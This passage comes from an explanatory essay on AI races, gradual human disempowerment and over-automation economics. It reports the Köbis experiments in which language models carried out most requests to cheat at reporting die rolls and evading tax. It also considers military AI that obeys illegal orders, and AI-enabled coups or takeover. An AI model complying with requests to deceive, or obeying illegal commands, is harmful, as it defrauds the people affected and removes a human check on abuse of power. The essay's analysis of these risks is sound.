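
Such limits need a measure that every company accepts. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to work together, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes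 a model capable and is easy to manipulate. Limiting perplexity would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns tasks by trial and error.

This is a serious problem for any agreement. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model know exactly what it means for a rival to stop. But if a developer can satisfy a limit on one measure while its models improve in other ways, its rivals will suspect that it has not slowed down. Still, it is encouraging that two fierce competitors were publicly discussing how to measure each other's progress, and that one had released figures.

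The next day, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* disclosed that each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies had told the American government first, and they withheld their methods and the names of the affected algorithms. Each also brought its own move to newer standards forward to the first half of 2027.

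Cooperation was easier in this case than in the race itself because both companies depend on secure communications, both had seen the danger for themselves, and neither had to give up a lead by keeping quiet. They were more like the groups in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment that knew where the catastrophe started and usually avoided it. The joint statement therefore shows that rivals can act together on a specific, recognised danger, but agreeing to build weaker models than they could would be a bigger concession.

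### Whether China would stop

In a passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. This is consistent with what he said at Davos if he thinks some competitors would never join a pause. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, the dispute is about how likely the other side is to be a type that never stops.

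Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China. Lifland would therefore pause research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If China was determined to race regardless, American companies would resume research, but as slowly as they could without losing.

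The offer is more likely to succeed if China has not already decided to race. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that China doesn't yet appear to be rushing towards superintelligence. American leaders often talk as if it were, and President Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues warn that a race could end in defeat, war, or the loss of human control over AI.

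If they are right about China, American developers could start a race by mistakenly believing that China would never stop. They would speed up, and China would then have a reason to speed up as well. But outsiders can't easily know a government's intentions, and those intentions can change quickly. A country that wrongly trusted its rival might find out too late, so Lifland's plan includes a way back into the race.

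### What the experts expected from rules

Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues estimated a 7 percent chance that competitive dynamics would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if "pragmatic mitigations" were adopted, about ten percentage points lower than without them. This was one of the largest reductions among the 24 risks in the survey. The experts assigned most of the responsibility for addressing nearly all the risks to governments and developers of general-purpose AI, though they considered users and the public more vulnerable.

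Saeri and colleagues describe a collective-action problem in which a careful developer pays for safety that mostly benefits others. Anthropic's six weeks and its request for laws that would bind its rivals both fit this account well.

The estimates are less reliable. Experts rated the severity only of risks in their own field, and people may choose to study a risk because they think it is serious. When the whole panel chose their three greatest concerns, competitive dynamics was not among the five most common answers. The survey also described pragmatic mitigations only as cost-effective efforts by organisations and governments, so one expert may have imagined a treaty with China and another a few new safety tests. Saeri and colleagues add that the large fall may partly reflect the high first estimate, which had further to fall.

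## What happens when institutions no longer need people

Races between developers are dangerous mainly because of haste. Automation could also do slower harm by removing human restraints on competition, even if every AI system did what its owner wanted. Employers and governments have treated people tolerably well partly because they needed workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If machines can fill all of those roles, employers and governments lose that reason to treat people well.

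### Six claims about human influence

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, set out the argument in six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people's interests fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because these systems can't run without human work and thought.
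3. If the systems need people less, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI will pursue the reward more effectively than people do.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to others, as when a rich industry pays for lobbying that makes it richer.
6. If all the systems drift away from human interests, people could lose the power to command resources or affect what happens, and perhaps even to feed themselves.

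The paper's argument depends mostly on the idea that people have influence because institutions need them. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, defended this idea in an August 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast about AI and other global problems. He argued that Western governments have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries because free and educated people made countries richer and stronger. Prussia, for example, began schooling ordinary people in the 1700s because musket armies needed educated soldiers, and the elite, who disliked the idea, could not risk losing wars.

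This history supports the defenders of competition, since rivalry between states helped to spread education. But rivalry had this effect because educated people were useful. If robots fight better than citizens and AI does the research, the same rivalry may reward governments that spend money on machines instead of schooling.

Being needed seems to protect people mainly when they can withhold their work and are hard to replace. Duvenaud said that "life can only get so bad when you're needed," but Caribbean sugar planters needed enslaved workers and often worked them to death, because they could buy more. The Khmer Rouge needed farmers and still killed about a fifth of Cambodia's people. Votes can protect people who are no longer useful. Democracies pay pensions to millions of people who no longer work or fight, partly because those people vote.

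Countries that live on oil offer a rough test of what happens when a government needs little from taxpayers and can use oil revenue to buy the army's loyalty. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, lists Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples and asserts that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil has made many citizens comfortable without giving them much say in government. Norwegians benefit from oil and still elect their government. Their country was already a democracy when it struck oil in 1969, which suggests that strong institutions can survive such wealth if they exist before it arrives.

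### From wages to political power

If machines become able to do most jobs, competition may force firms to use them, as it forced Marx's factory owners to buy looms. Displaced weavers could look for other work, but Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete for the new jobs too. Young people would then have less reason to train for skilled work, which would make machines even more attractive to employers. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone.

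An example with invented numbers shows what could happen to a government's finances. In this example, workers own no property and the government taxes all income at 30 percent.

| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| **National income** | 100 | 300 |
| **Wages** | 60 | 15 |
| **Income from machines and other property** | 40 | 285 |
| **Tax on wages** | 18 | 4.5 |
| **Tax on property income** | 12 | 85.5 |
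| **Share of tax that comes from wages** | 60% | 5% |

The government can now pay workers a benefit of 60 and still have 30 left, which is as much as it used to collect in total. Workers have 70.5 to spend after tax, compared with 42 before. But a general strike would now cost the government 5 percent of its revenue, down from at least 60 percent. Workers also get 85 percent of their spending money from the government, which could halve the benefit and lose almost nothing.

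Redistribution replaces lost wages, but it makes people depend more on the state just when the state depends less on them. Kulveit and colleagues call this a shifted burden. Companies that profit from automation can also use their wealth to lobby against the taxes that fund redistribution.

### When lost influence would be existential

The workers in this example are richer than before but have less influence, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks prosperous, because machines can make more profitable use of land and energy. If a family's income rises by 2 percent a year while the prices of food, housing and heating rise by 5 percent, after 25 years the family can afford only about half as much of them. Duvenaud expects a long and comfortable period before any such decline, which would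 begin only when the machine economy ran short of something like land or power.

Neither kind of disempowerment is automatically existential, since people often delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the rules. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore count disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way of ever regaining it. Relative disempowerment is existential only if the future is also far worse than the one people would have chosen. Duvenaud accepts that machines may make most decisions even in a good future, as long as people would approve if asked.

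Absolute disempowerment would more obviously ruin people's prospects, but to be existential it would have to reach every country that could help the others recover. If a few owners or officials stayed in control, humanity as a whole would not have lost control to machines, though the result could still be existential if nobody could ever remove them.

### Strikers, officials and soldiers who refuse

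A worker who strikes gives up wages so that colleagues can earn more, and a soldier who won't fire on a crowd may go to prison. Both make sacrifices for other people, so their refusal is a form of cooperation, even if their employer or commander sees it as the opposite.

In the Kapp Putsch of March 1920, right-wing troops occupied Berlin and declared a new government. Workers held a general strike, many civil servants refused to carry out the new rulers' orders, and the coup collapsed within days. But army leaders had also refused to defend the elected government against fellow soldiers, which helped the plotters.

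One person's refusal is often not enough. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, so the government imprisoned him and sent other commanders. Soldiers and strikers, like the conditional cooperators in public-goods games, are probably more willing to hold out when they expect others to do the same.

Suppose an illegal order needs ten officers to carry it out, and each has a 20 percent chance of refusing, whatever the others do. The chance that all ten obey is about 11 percent (0.8¹⁰). If the order needs only one officer, who controls an army of robots and has the same chance of refusing, the chance of obedience rises to 80 percent.

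Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could help small groups stage coups, has warned about this kind of change. As Duvenaud explained to 80,000 Hours, a plotter today has to win over many commanders and soldiers. If somebody announces on the radio that he is the new president, officials can call soldiers they know to check. With a robot army, whoever had administrator access would hold power, and outsiders might not be able to tell who that was.

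Strikes and protests would also lose force. Canadian truckers who opposed a vaccine rule drove to the capital in 2022 and blocked its streets for weeks. Duvenaud said nobody will be able to do that once people no longer have big trucks, and he expects governments to restrict protest because unemployed people will have so much time for it. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, doubted that rivalry between countries would be fierce enough to force a democracy to do this while its citizens still had money and wanted to keep their rights.

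Military AI could refuse orders too. If developers trained it to reject illegal commands, every copy might do so without fear of prison. But if the training failed or somebody removed that training, they might all obey, whereas ten officers would be unlikely to all make the same mistake.

### Delegation with and without second thoughts

Experiments offer some evidence on what happens when machines act for people. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked people to report ten private rolls of a die. People earned one cent for reporting a one, two cents for a two, and so on up to six. Some people reported the rolls themselves, and others had a machine do it.

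| How people reported their rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| **Reported them personally** | 95% |
| **Gave a machine a rule for each number** | about 75% |
| **Chose example data to train a machine** | about 50% |
| **Set a dial between accuracy and profit** | about 15% |

People cheated most when they could leave the details to the machine. Turning a dial towards profit probably feels less like lying than telling it to report a two as a six.

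In another experiment, people wrote instructions in ordinary language for human and machine agents. They asked both to cheat about equally often, but the machines were much more likely to comply. Across this die game and a second game about tax evasion, human agents carried out about 25 to 40 percent of the requests to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. Machines carried out about 95 percent of such requests in the die game and 60 percent in the tax game.

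This is direct evidence that automation can remove a human restraint, though only a few cents were at stake in the die game. The machines were language models from 2023 and 2024, which newer ones have since replaced. Their obedience also depended partly on design. The models cheated far less when Köbis and colleagues added an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls to the end of the instructions, while a general reminder about honesty was less effective. But an employer who wants a machine to cheat is unlikely to add such a ban.

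Delegation can also make people more cooperative. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022) had groups of six play a game in which they would probably lose everything unless they jointly contributed enough. Eight of 12 groups reached the target when people played for themselves, compared with 13 of 15 when each player chose one of five programs to play instead. When players customised a program, seven of eight groups succeeded. With so few groups, a gap at least as large as the one between 8 of 12 and 13 of 15 would appear about one time in five even if choosing a program made no difference.

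Of the programs that players customised, 41 percent gave more when others gave too little, the opposite of the behaviour that makes contributions collapse in public-goods games. But a later study, *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025), found that people can set such programs imprecisely. A program that gives slightly too little can miss the target if its owner can't step in to correct it.

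The two sets of results are compatible if delegation mainly removes second thoughts. Second thoughts tempt people to stop contributing in the collective-risk game but discourage them from cheating in the die game. A ruler planning a coup would prefer soldiers who don't have second thoughts.

### Davidson's objections and Kulveit's replies

Davidson doubts that all of humanity would lose power in this way. He thinks the most convincing versions of the argument either assume that AI systems don't do what people want or end with a few people holding most of the power. He guesses that each of these is about ten times as likely as well-aligned AI disempowering everyone. Jan Kulveit, the paper's lead author, has replied on several points.

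Davidson's main economic objection is that people will still own the machines. Wages may vanish, but the owners will receive the profits, and AI can invest their money for them. AI systems may accumulate little wealth, because they are easy to copy and competition would push their pay down to the cost of running them. Kulveit answers that investors may miss the firms that matter in such a fast-changing economy, and that property rights protect owners only as far as the state enforces them. Davidson asks how this differs from today. One good answer is that people who lose their savings now can go back to work, which they couldn't do if their labour were worth nothing.

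Duvenaud offers the English aristocracy as a warning. Aristocrats owned the land and had political connections, but most of them missed out on the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution. He also noted in 2025 that ordinary people could not buy shares in Anthropic or xAI. Anthropic's shares were trading by November 2026. In any case, such barriers favour rich people over poor people rather than machines over people, so they fit Davidson's forecast of concentrated power better than the loss of all human control.

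Kulveit adds that people can own something in name only. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs collects British taxes, but the king has hardly any say in how the government spends them. This example is less helpful than it looks, because English kings lost their power partly by force. Parliament's side executed Charles I, and his son James II fled after an invasion. If machines had to win power like that, the takeover would be violent rather than gradual.

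Davidson suggests that governments could tax away more than half of whatever AI systems earn and give it to people. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which discusses a legal form of company for AI agents, adds that taxes may discourage machines less than people, since machines may not want leisure. Kulveit again replies that this makes everyone more dependent on the state. Davidson's partial solution is to give people money once, require them to invest it and let them live on the returns. To do harm, a government would then have to take something away rather than just fail to renew a payment. But a government with nothing to fear from its citizens might take it anyway, so *Position* urges governments to pass such taxes early, while they still have a reason to.

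Davidson also expects AI to help voters and leaders protect themselves. Everyone could have an assistant that represented their political interests, and honest AI advisers would warn presidents and company heads who were about to lose control. Since only a few dozen people run the leading states and AI companies, he thinks they could agree to stop. Kulveit expects a government's AI to serve the institution rather than the person at the top, who often serves the institution more than they direct it. An AI that obeyed the president personally would be a step towards dictatorship, and officials and citizens would fight it. Davidson asks why leaders would not see the danger and change the AI's goals.

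That reply is strong where leaders have honest advisers and control their own machines, but ordinary voters may have neither. Duvenaud doubts that governments would let people use AI that could organise an effective protest against them.

Davidson and Kulveit also disagree about culture. Davidson thinks people with money will shape what AI produces through what they choose to watch and read. Kulveit replies that culture shapes what people want in the first place. He mentions anonymous accounts run by people in India and Pakistan who have almost no economic power but still influence American political debate, including some of its very rich participants.

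Davidson's objections give reason to think it less likely that everyone will lose control, but they offer little reassurance to people with no savings. Both defenders and critics of competition have reason to fear a small group that nobody can remove from power.

### Whether people would resist in time

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects instead that people in these scenarios hardly fight back. Kulveit and colleagues describe many ways in which one loss of influence leads to another, but few in which a loss provokes resistance. In 1811 and 1812 the Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines that threatened their jobs. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike for rules on AI, and other opponents have gone on hunger strike or tried to corrupt the data that developers use. Jedlička adds that the workers now facing replacement are often skilled professionals,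 who may be better at organising. He also expects countries to develop differently, because Europe protects workers more than the United States does and the Communist Party keeps tight control over AI in China.

But the Luddites lost. The British government sent about 12,000 soldiers against them, and the soldiers obeyed. Differences between countries help only if the countries that keep people in charge can compete with those that don't.

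Davidson thinks a gradual danger would give people time to understand it and respond. That time helps only if they act while institutions still need them, because strikes and protests grow weaker as automation advances. But Duvenaud thinks people will probably lose influence slowly only at first, until a coup or an AI takeover finishes the process quickly.

Duvenaud puts the chance of "doom" by 2100, meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values, at 70 to 80 percent, according to Wiblin's summary of the interview. That figure is hard to justify from the economic argument alone. Duvenaud admits he cannot decisively rule out people collecting a small share of the machine economy forever, and a small share of an economy thousands of times larger than today's could keep everyone in comfort.

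## Whether competing firms automate too much

A small share of a much richer economy would keep people comfortable only if automation makes the economy richer. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, published in March 2026, Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas model competing firms that automate so much that they hurt their own profits as well as their workers. Over-automation here means automating more than the firms would if they decided jointly. Ganz (2026), in *Marx, Keynes, and A.I.*, recognises the model as Marx's idea of coercive competition in the language of conventional economics.

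### The layoff trap

Workers are also customers. When a firm replaces a worker with AI, it saves *s*, the difference between the wage and the cost of the AI. The worker then has less to spend, and the firms in the industry together lose sales worth *l*. In the model, the firms share this loss equally, so if there are *N* firms, the one that laid off the worker keeps all of *s* but loses only *l* ÷ *N*.

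Suppose the wage is 1 and the AI costs 0.3, so the saving *s* is 0.7. Displaced workers replace 30 percent of their lost wages in other ways, and workers spend half of their income on the industry's products. Each layoff lowers a worker's income by 0.7 and the industry's sales by half of that, or 0.35. If ten firms share those sales equally, the firm that lays off the worker saves 0.7 and loses 0.035 in sales, while the other nine lose a total of 0.315.

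Some positions are harder to automate than others. A firm starts with the easiest, and the cost of fitting AI into the next one is *k* times the share it has already automated. If *k* is 1, this costs 0.2 when a fifth of the positions are gone and 0.5 when half are. The firm stops when the saving no longer covers this cost and its own lost sales:

share that competing firms automate = (*s* − *l* ÷ *N*) ÷ *k*.

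If the firms decided jointly, they would count all of the lost sales:

share they would choose jointly = (*s* − *l*) ÷ *k*.

When every firm automates the same share *a*, each gains (*s* − *l*)*a* − *ka*² ÷ 2 per position compared with no automation. At 35 percent, the gain is 0.1225 − 0.06125, or about 0.061. At 70 percent, it is 0.245 − 0.245, or zero.

| | Share automated | Firm's gain per position | Workers' income per position |
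|---|---|---|---|
| **Joint decision** | 35% | 0.061 | 0.76 |
| **Two firms** | 52.5% | 0.046 | 0.63 |
| **Ten firms** | 66.5% | 0.012 | 0.53 |
| **Very many firms** | 70% | 0 | 0.51 |

The gain reaches exactly zero only because *l* is half of *s* in this example. If *l* were 0.45 and there were very many firms, each would end up 0.07 per position worse off than if no firm had automated.

An agreement to limit automation would be hard to keep. If one of ten firms left an agreement to automate 35 percent, it would earn about 0.10 per position instead of 0.061, even after the other nine adjusted. Falk and Tsoukalas add that firms can't easily see how their rivals organise their work, and that automation is costly to undo. As in Fudenberg and Koh's model of a race, restraint is easier when each firm can see what the others are doing.

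### What happens when AI gets cheap

The trap can disappear as AI improves. Suppose that fitting AI into a firm costs nothing, so that firms automate either everything or nothing. Each firm automates everything if *s* is more than *l* ÷ *N*, but when all the firms do so, they lose if *s* is less than *l*. They are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma only if *s* is between *l* ÷ *N* and *l*.

With ten firms and *l* at 0.35, the dilemma arises only if *s* is between 0.035 and 0.35, which means the AI costs between 65 and 96.5 percent of the wage. If it costs 80 percent, each firm saves 0.2 per position but loses 0.35 in sales once everyone has automated, and still can't do better by holding back on its own. If it costs 30 percent, each firm gains 0.35 per position when they all automate everything, so they would choose to do so jointly. The firms then have no dilemma, but their workers still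 lose their jobs.

Where integration is costly, the gap lasts longer but can still close. If *k* falls from 1 to 0.5, ten competing firms automate everything, though they would jointly choose to automate 70 percent. If it falls to 0.35, they would also jointly choose to automate everything.

Falk and Tsoukalas say that "better" AI, meaning AI that produces more per position than a person does, makes excess automation worse. Each firm automates more in the hope of taking sales from its rivals, but the gains cancel out when they all do so. This result holds only while firms still leave some positions to people.

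### Where the lost sales go

In the basic model, AI produces as much per position as a worker, so the firms have as many goods to sell as before. When people spend less, prices fall until everything sells. If customers originally spent 2 per position, automating 70 percent of positions would cut prices by about 12 percent, so a pensioner with a fixed income could buy 14 percent more.

The firms' lost sales are therefore a gain for their customers, and the joint optimum leaves that gain out. For one automated position, before the cost of integration, the worker loses 0.7, the firms gain 0.35 and the customers gain about 0.35. The total is zero because the AI costs as much as the displaced worker earns elsewhere, 0.3. Any integration cost makes the total negative, so counting the customers' gain doesn't justify automation in this example.

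But it does change the explanation of the problem, which is that people lose their jobs and find nothing nearly as valuable to do. If they found work worth 0.8, each automated position would add 0.5 before integration costs. Firms would still automate somewhat too much, because they compare the cost of AI with the wage instead of with what the worker could produce elsewhere.

### The tax and the basic income

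Falk and Tsoukalas recommend a tax on each automated position equal to the sales that the other firms lose, *l* × (1 − 1 ÷ *N*). With ten firms, the tax is 0.315, which raises the cost of AI from 0.3 to 0.615. Each firm then chooses to automate 35 percent.

In the model, a universal basic income doesn't change how much firms automate. Suppose it adds 0.2 per position to every firm's sales. A firm gets the 0.2 whether it automates nothing or everything, so its most profitable choice stays the same. A tax on profits fails for a similar reason. If the government takes 30 percent of a firm's profits, the choice that earned the most before the tax still earns the most after it. Falk and Tsoukalas think a basic income would still help people live through the change, and they call it a complement to the automation tax.

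The basic-income advocate Scott Santens, in *Economists Just Proved UBI Can't Stop AI Layoffs*, objects that the economists assumed their conclusion by treating a basic income as a fixed sum that changes nobody's behaviour. With a guaranteed income, people could afford to retrain, start a business or wait for a better job, and so might replace more of their lost wages. That would narrow the gap in the model.

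This is a fair objection, but it's uncertain whether a basic income would have that effect. It could also let people work less. Santens cites research finding that Alaska's yearly dividend, paid to residents since 1982, had no effect on total employment and increased part-time work. This is some evidence that a modest payment doesn't stop people from working, but it is weak evidence on whether laid-off workers with a basic income would find better jobs.

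Santens also rejects the comparison with pollution because automation is usually useful, and would rather tax automation to share the gains than to slow it down. These aims can conflict: in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026), a tax just high enough to prevent all automation raises no money.

In Chicago Booth Review's *How Taxing AI Could Save Jobs*, the economist Raghuram Rajan proposes a tax on AI tokens, the small units of text that AI companies charge for. He favors the tax because American firms pay social security contributions for workers but not for AI. It would start low and rise gradually. AI companies already count tokens, so the tax would be easier to collect than one on automated positions. But it would also fall on a nurse who uses AI to treat more patients. Either tax could drive work to countries that don't have one.

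The right tax also depends on how much lost income displaced workers recover, which nobody knows in advance for AI. If they recover all of it, the tax that Falk and Tsoukalas recommend is zero.

### If human teams can still pay

In Falk and Tsoukalas's model, a firm's best choice is the same whatever its rivals do. Banerjee and Wang (2026), in *The Reverse Big Push*, show that the best choice can depend on rivals when human teams earn more on each sale. They study local service firms, such as law practices and design studios, that already use AI and must decide whether to keep specialists working alongside it. Clients pay more for the specialists' work, but the firm must pay the specialists' salaries even when business is slow. An automated firm pays for AI only as orders come in.

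Suppose a firm with a full team pays £60 in wages and keeps 90p of each pound of sales after paying for AI, while an automated firm pays £20 and keeps 50p. Workers spend half their wages at local firms, so each firm sells £20 more when they all keep their teams than when they all automate.

| | Sales per firm | Profit with a team | Profit if automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Other firms keep their teams** | 110 | 39 | 35 |
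| **Other firms automate** | 90 | 21 | 25 |

Each firm does best by copying the others, and all of them prefer that everyone keep a team. But a firm that rebuilt its team alone in an automated town would lose 4. As in the earlier game where trust could settle the outcome, whether the town prospers or slumps may depend on which the firms expect.

Banerjee and Wang also propose a different remedy, a payment from automated firms to firms with teams, like the credits that makers of petrol cars buy from makers of electric ones. The payment could end once firms had teams again, because every firm would then want to keep its own.

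The result depends on people continuing to improve the service enough for clients to pay for it. That is more plausible for a law practice than for a call centre, and it may stop being true of law practices. The result also depends on AI fees leaving the region, which can't happen for the world as a whole because the AI company's staff and owners spend money too.

### Whether demand comes back

Brian Albrecht made a similar point about a different forecast a month before the layoff-trap paper appeared. In Economic Forces' *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* (2026), he criticised a popular scenario in which layoffs and falling spending feed each other until the economy collapses. He argued that everything the economy produces is income for somebody, so money that no longer goes to workers goes to owners, who spend or invest it. Falling prices also encourage people to buy more.

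Falk and Tsoukalas did consider owners' spending. In their model, if owners spend half of their profits in the industry, ten firms automate about 64 percent of positions instead of 66.5 percent, still far above 35 percent. But the model has only one industry, so it leaves out the jobs that owners' other spending would support elsewhere. Albrecht's argument is therefore a strong reason to doubt that the whole economy would permanently lack customers, but a weaker reason to doubt a sudden shortage, because frightened people and firms may hold on to their money for a while, as they do in recessions.

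Workers can also regain income by doing new kinds of work. In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo distinguish the displacement effect, in which machines take over tasks, from the reinstatement effect, in which new tasks bring back demand for labour. They estimate that from 1947 to 1987 automation reduced demand for labour in the United States by about half a percent a year, and that new tasks added about as much. Over the next thirty years, automation reduced demand by about 0.7 percent a year, while new tasks added about half of that.

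Bank tellers are a common example. Cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and at first employed more tellers. Teller jobs have since declined as customers began banking on their phones.

In the layoff-trap model, whether competing firms automate too much, and by how much, depends on how much of their lost income displaced workers recover. If they recover 120 percent, each layoff increases sales, and ten competing firms automate too little, 71 percent instead of the 80 they would choose jointly. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan (1993) found that long-serving American workers who lost their jobs at struggling firms still earned about a quarter less several years later. If displaced workers recover 75 percent, ten firms automate about 69 percent instead of 57.5. That is still too much, but the excess is about a third of that in the first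 example.

The new work often goes to people other than those who lost the old work, so demand can recover even when laid-off workers don't. But Acemoglu and Restrepo's figures are for machines that could seldom do the new tasks too. If AI can do them, the past is a poor guide to whether demand will recover.

### Jobs in 2026

*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) finds no sign of displacement across the economy as a whole in payroll records covering millions of American workers. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 11 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, while it rose by about 10 percent for people of the same age in less exposed jobs. Employment in the first group is therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the second. A year earlier the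 gap was 15 percent.

Firms seem to have hired fewer young people rather than fired more of them. The declines in employment are concentrated in jobs where people use AI to do the work for them. Employment is flat or rising in jobs where AI mostly helps workers, so the effect of AI on jobs depends partly on how firms use it.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the gap AI caused. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in their data than in national surveys. In an earlier reply to critics (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026), they found that with the fullest set of controls the decline became statistically significant only in 2024, so AI is unlikely to explain all of the earlier fall.

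According to the Stanford policy institute SIEPR, other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers exposed to AI in Britain and the United States. These effects began in 2022, but ChatGPT came out only in November of that year, so AI may not explain the earliest ones.

Falk and Tsoukalas point to large layoffs that companies have attributed to AI. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI Layoff Announcements Are a Poor Proxy for AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026) gives reasons to distrust such announcements. The first is that companies' explanations are unreliable, since a company may prefer to credit AI rather than admit that it hired too many people.

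None of these figures tests the layoff trap directly, because young people could lose jobs to AI even if firms automated only as much as they would jointly choose. Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for industries where mass layoffs and falling profits occur together, since a technology that cuts costs should normally raise profits. They accept that layoffs have not yet been large or fast enough to show this pattern.

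They also expect the problem to be worst in industries with many competing firms. Rajan cites a May 2026 survey in which 20 percent of American firms with fewer than 20 employees used AI, compared with 37 percent of those with at least 250. This suggests that for many small firms, the difficulty of installing AI still outweighs the pressure from competition. It doesn't refute the prediction, because a large firm can have many competitors and using AI is not the same as replacing workers.

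### From lost sales to catastrophe

Even with very many firms, the outcome in the first example is an ordinary economic loss. The industry produces as much as before, its workers earn about half as much, and its owners are no better off. Automation stops at 70 percent, and a government that noticed the problem ten years late could still introduce the tax.

This loss would become an existential risk only if it caused some other, irreversible harm. A deep slump might do so through politics. The Depression of the 1930s ended, but mass unemployment helped bring the Nazis to power in Germany, and a war between today's nuclear powers could be much worse than the Second World War. This argument requires a severe slump, a dangerous government and a war from which humanity never recovers, and the layoff-trap model gives no reason to expect any of them.

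Workers who are no longer needed could also lose their political influence for good. This danger doesn't depend on over-automation, and it may be greatest when over-automation has disappeared. If AI costs 0.3 and is free to install, the tax of 0.315 makes each of ten firms pay for its rivals' lost sales. The firms still automate everything, which leaves nobody in the industry with work, and each firm ends up 0.035 per position better off than if nobody had automated.

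## How defenders of competition answer

Defenders of competition can accept that rivals sometimes automate too much or race too fast, and still believe that stopping them would be more dangerous. Some also argue that faster progress would make people safer.

### Rivals as a check on tyranny

If a world government became tyrannical, it would have no neighbours strong enough to remove it. Neighbours ended two tyrannies in 1979. An invading Vietnamese army captured Cambodia's capital in January and drove the Khmer Rouge from power, and three months later Tanzanian troops drove Idi Amin out of Uganda. The philosopher Toby Ord calls the worst case a "world in chains", a global regime whose surveillance and indoctrination make resistance impossible. *AI acceleration*, an essay from Faster, Please! in favour of faster progress, likens it to *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, "but worse and neverending." Automation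 makes this fear more reasonable, because machines could replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse orders.

But rivalry can produce a single ruler. Seven Chinese states fought one another until 221 BCE, when Qin conquered its last rival. A race to build powerful AI could end the same way if the winner's lead became too large for anyone to challenge. People who want to preserve competition therefore have a reason to support some limits on it, just as they support laws against monopolies.

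How much power a restriction requires also depends on what it restricts. International inspectors visit nuclear plants in many countries without governing those countries. Inspecting a limited number of very large data centres might work the same way. If people could build dangerous AI on ordinary computers, enforcement would require watching almost everyone, and the fear of tyranny would be much harder to answer.

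Even then, the choice would depend on how dangerous rivalry is. Suppose a world authority has a 10 percent chance of becoming a permanent tyranny, and unrestrained rivalry has a 0.1 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe each year. The cumulative risk from rivalry would exceed 10 percent after about 105 years. If the yearly chance were 1 percent, this would take less than 11 years.

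### Hanson on cultural drift

The economist Robin Hanson thinks much of modern life has too little competition. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he argues that cultures evolve through selection, much as species do. He says most of this selection came from war among farming societies, and has come from capitalism since. Hanson accepts that people see both as close to "evil", but thinks such harsh competition has driven most human evolution.

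In a passage quoted on Overcoming Bias, Hanson says that hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures have given way to a few hundred national ones, and then to a single elite culture. Cultures now rarely die, because people are rich, healthy and peaceful. A thousand villages that raise children differently can learn from one another's failures, but if the whole world raises them the same way and it goes badly, nobody has a better example to copy.

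Hanson expects that areas of life not run by capitalism will drift into dysfunction. Low birth rates are a likely example. If women have 1.4 children each, every generation is about a third smaller than the last. Hanson thinks fast-growing, isolated groups such as the Amish might eventually replace today's civilisation. He opposes a world government that would suppress competition to protect our shared values, because those values are drifting too. He would rather let capitalism run most things, with governments run for profit and investors paying parents to raise profitable children.

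Hanson's explanation partly counts against his remedy. Competition between nations helped destroy the variety of peasant cultures whose loss he regrets. Some of the lowest birth rates are in South Korea, Hong Kong and Singapore, which have strong market economies and fierce competition for school places and jobs. A reader of Overcoming Bias also suggests that people reason badly about social change partly because competition for attention drowns out careful voices.

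Hendrycks and Carlsmith emphasise that a custom can also spread without being good for anyone. They largely agree with Hanson about how selection works but are much less willing to accept what it favours. Hanson hopes that capitalists' control of AI will make the transition quicker and less painful. Relying on this is risky if AI agents become the best competitors, because people may be of little use in a culture well adapted to an economy of machines.

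### Lives lost by waiting

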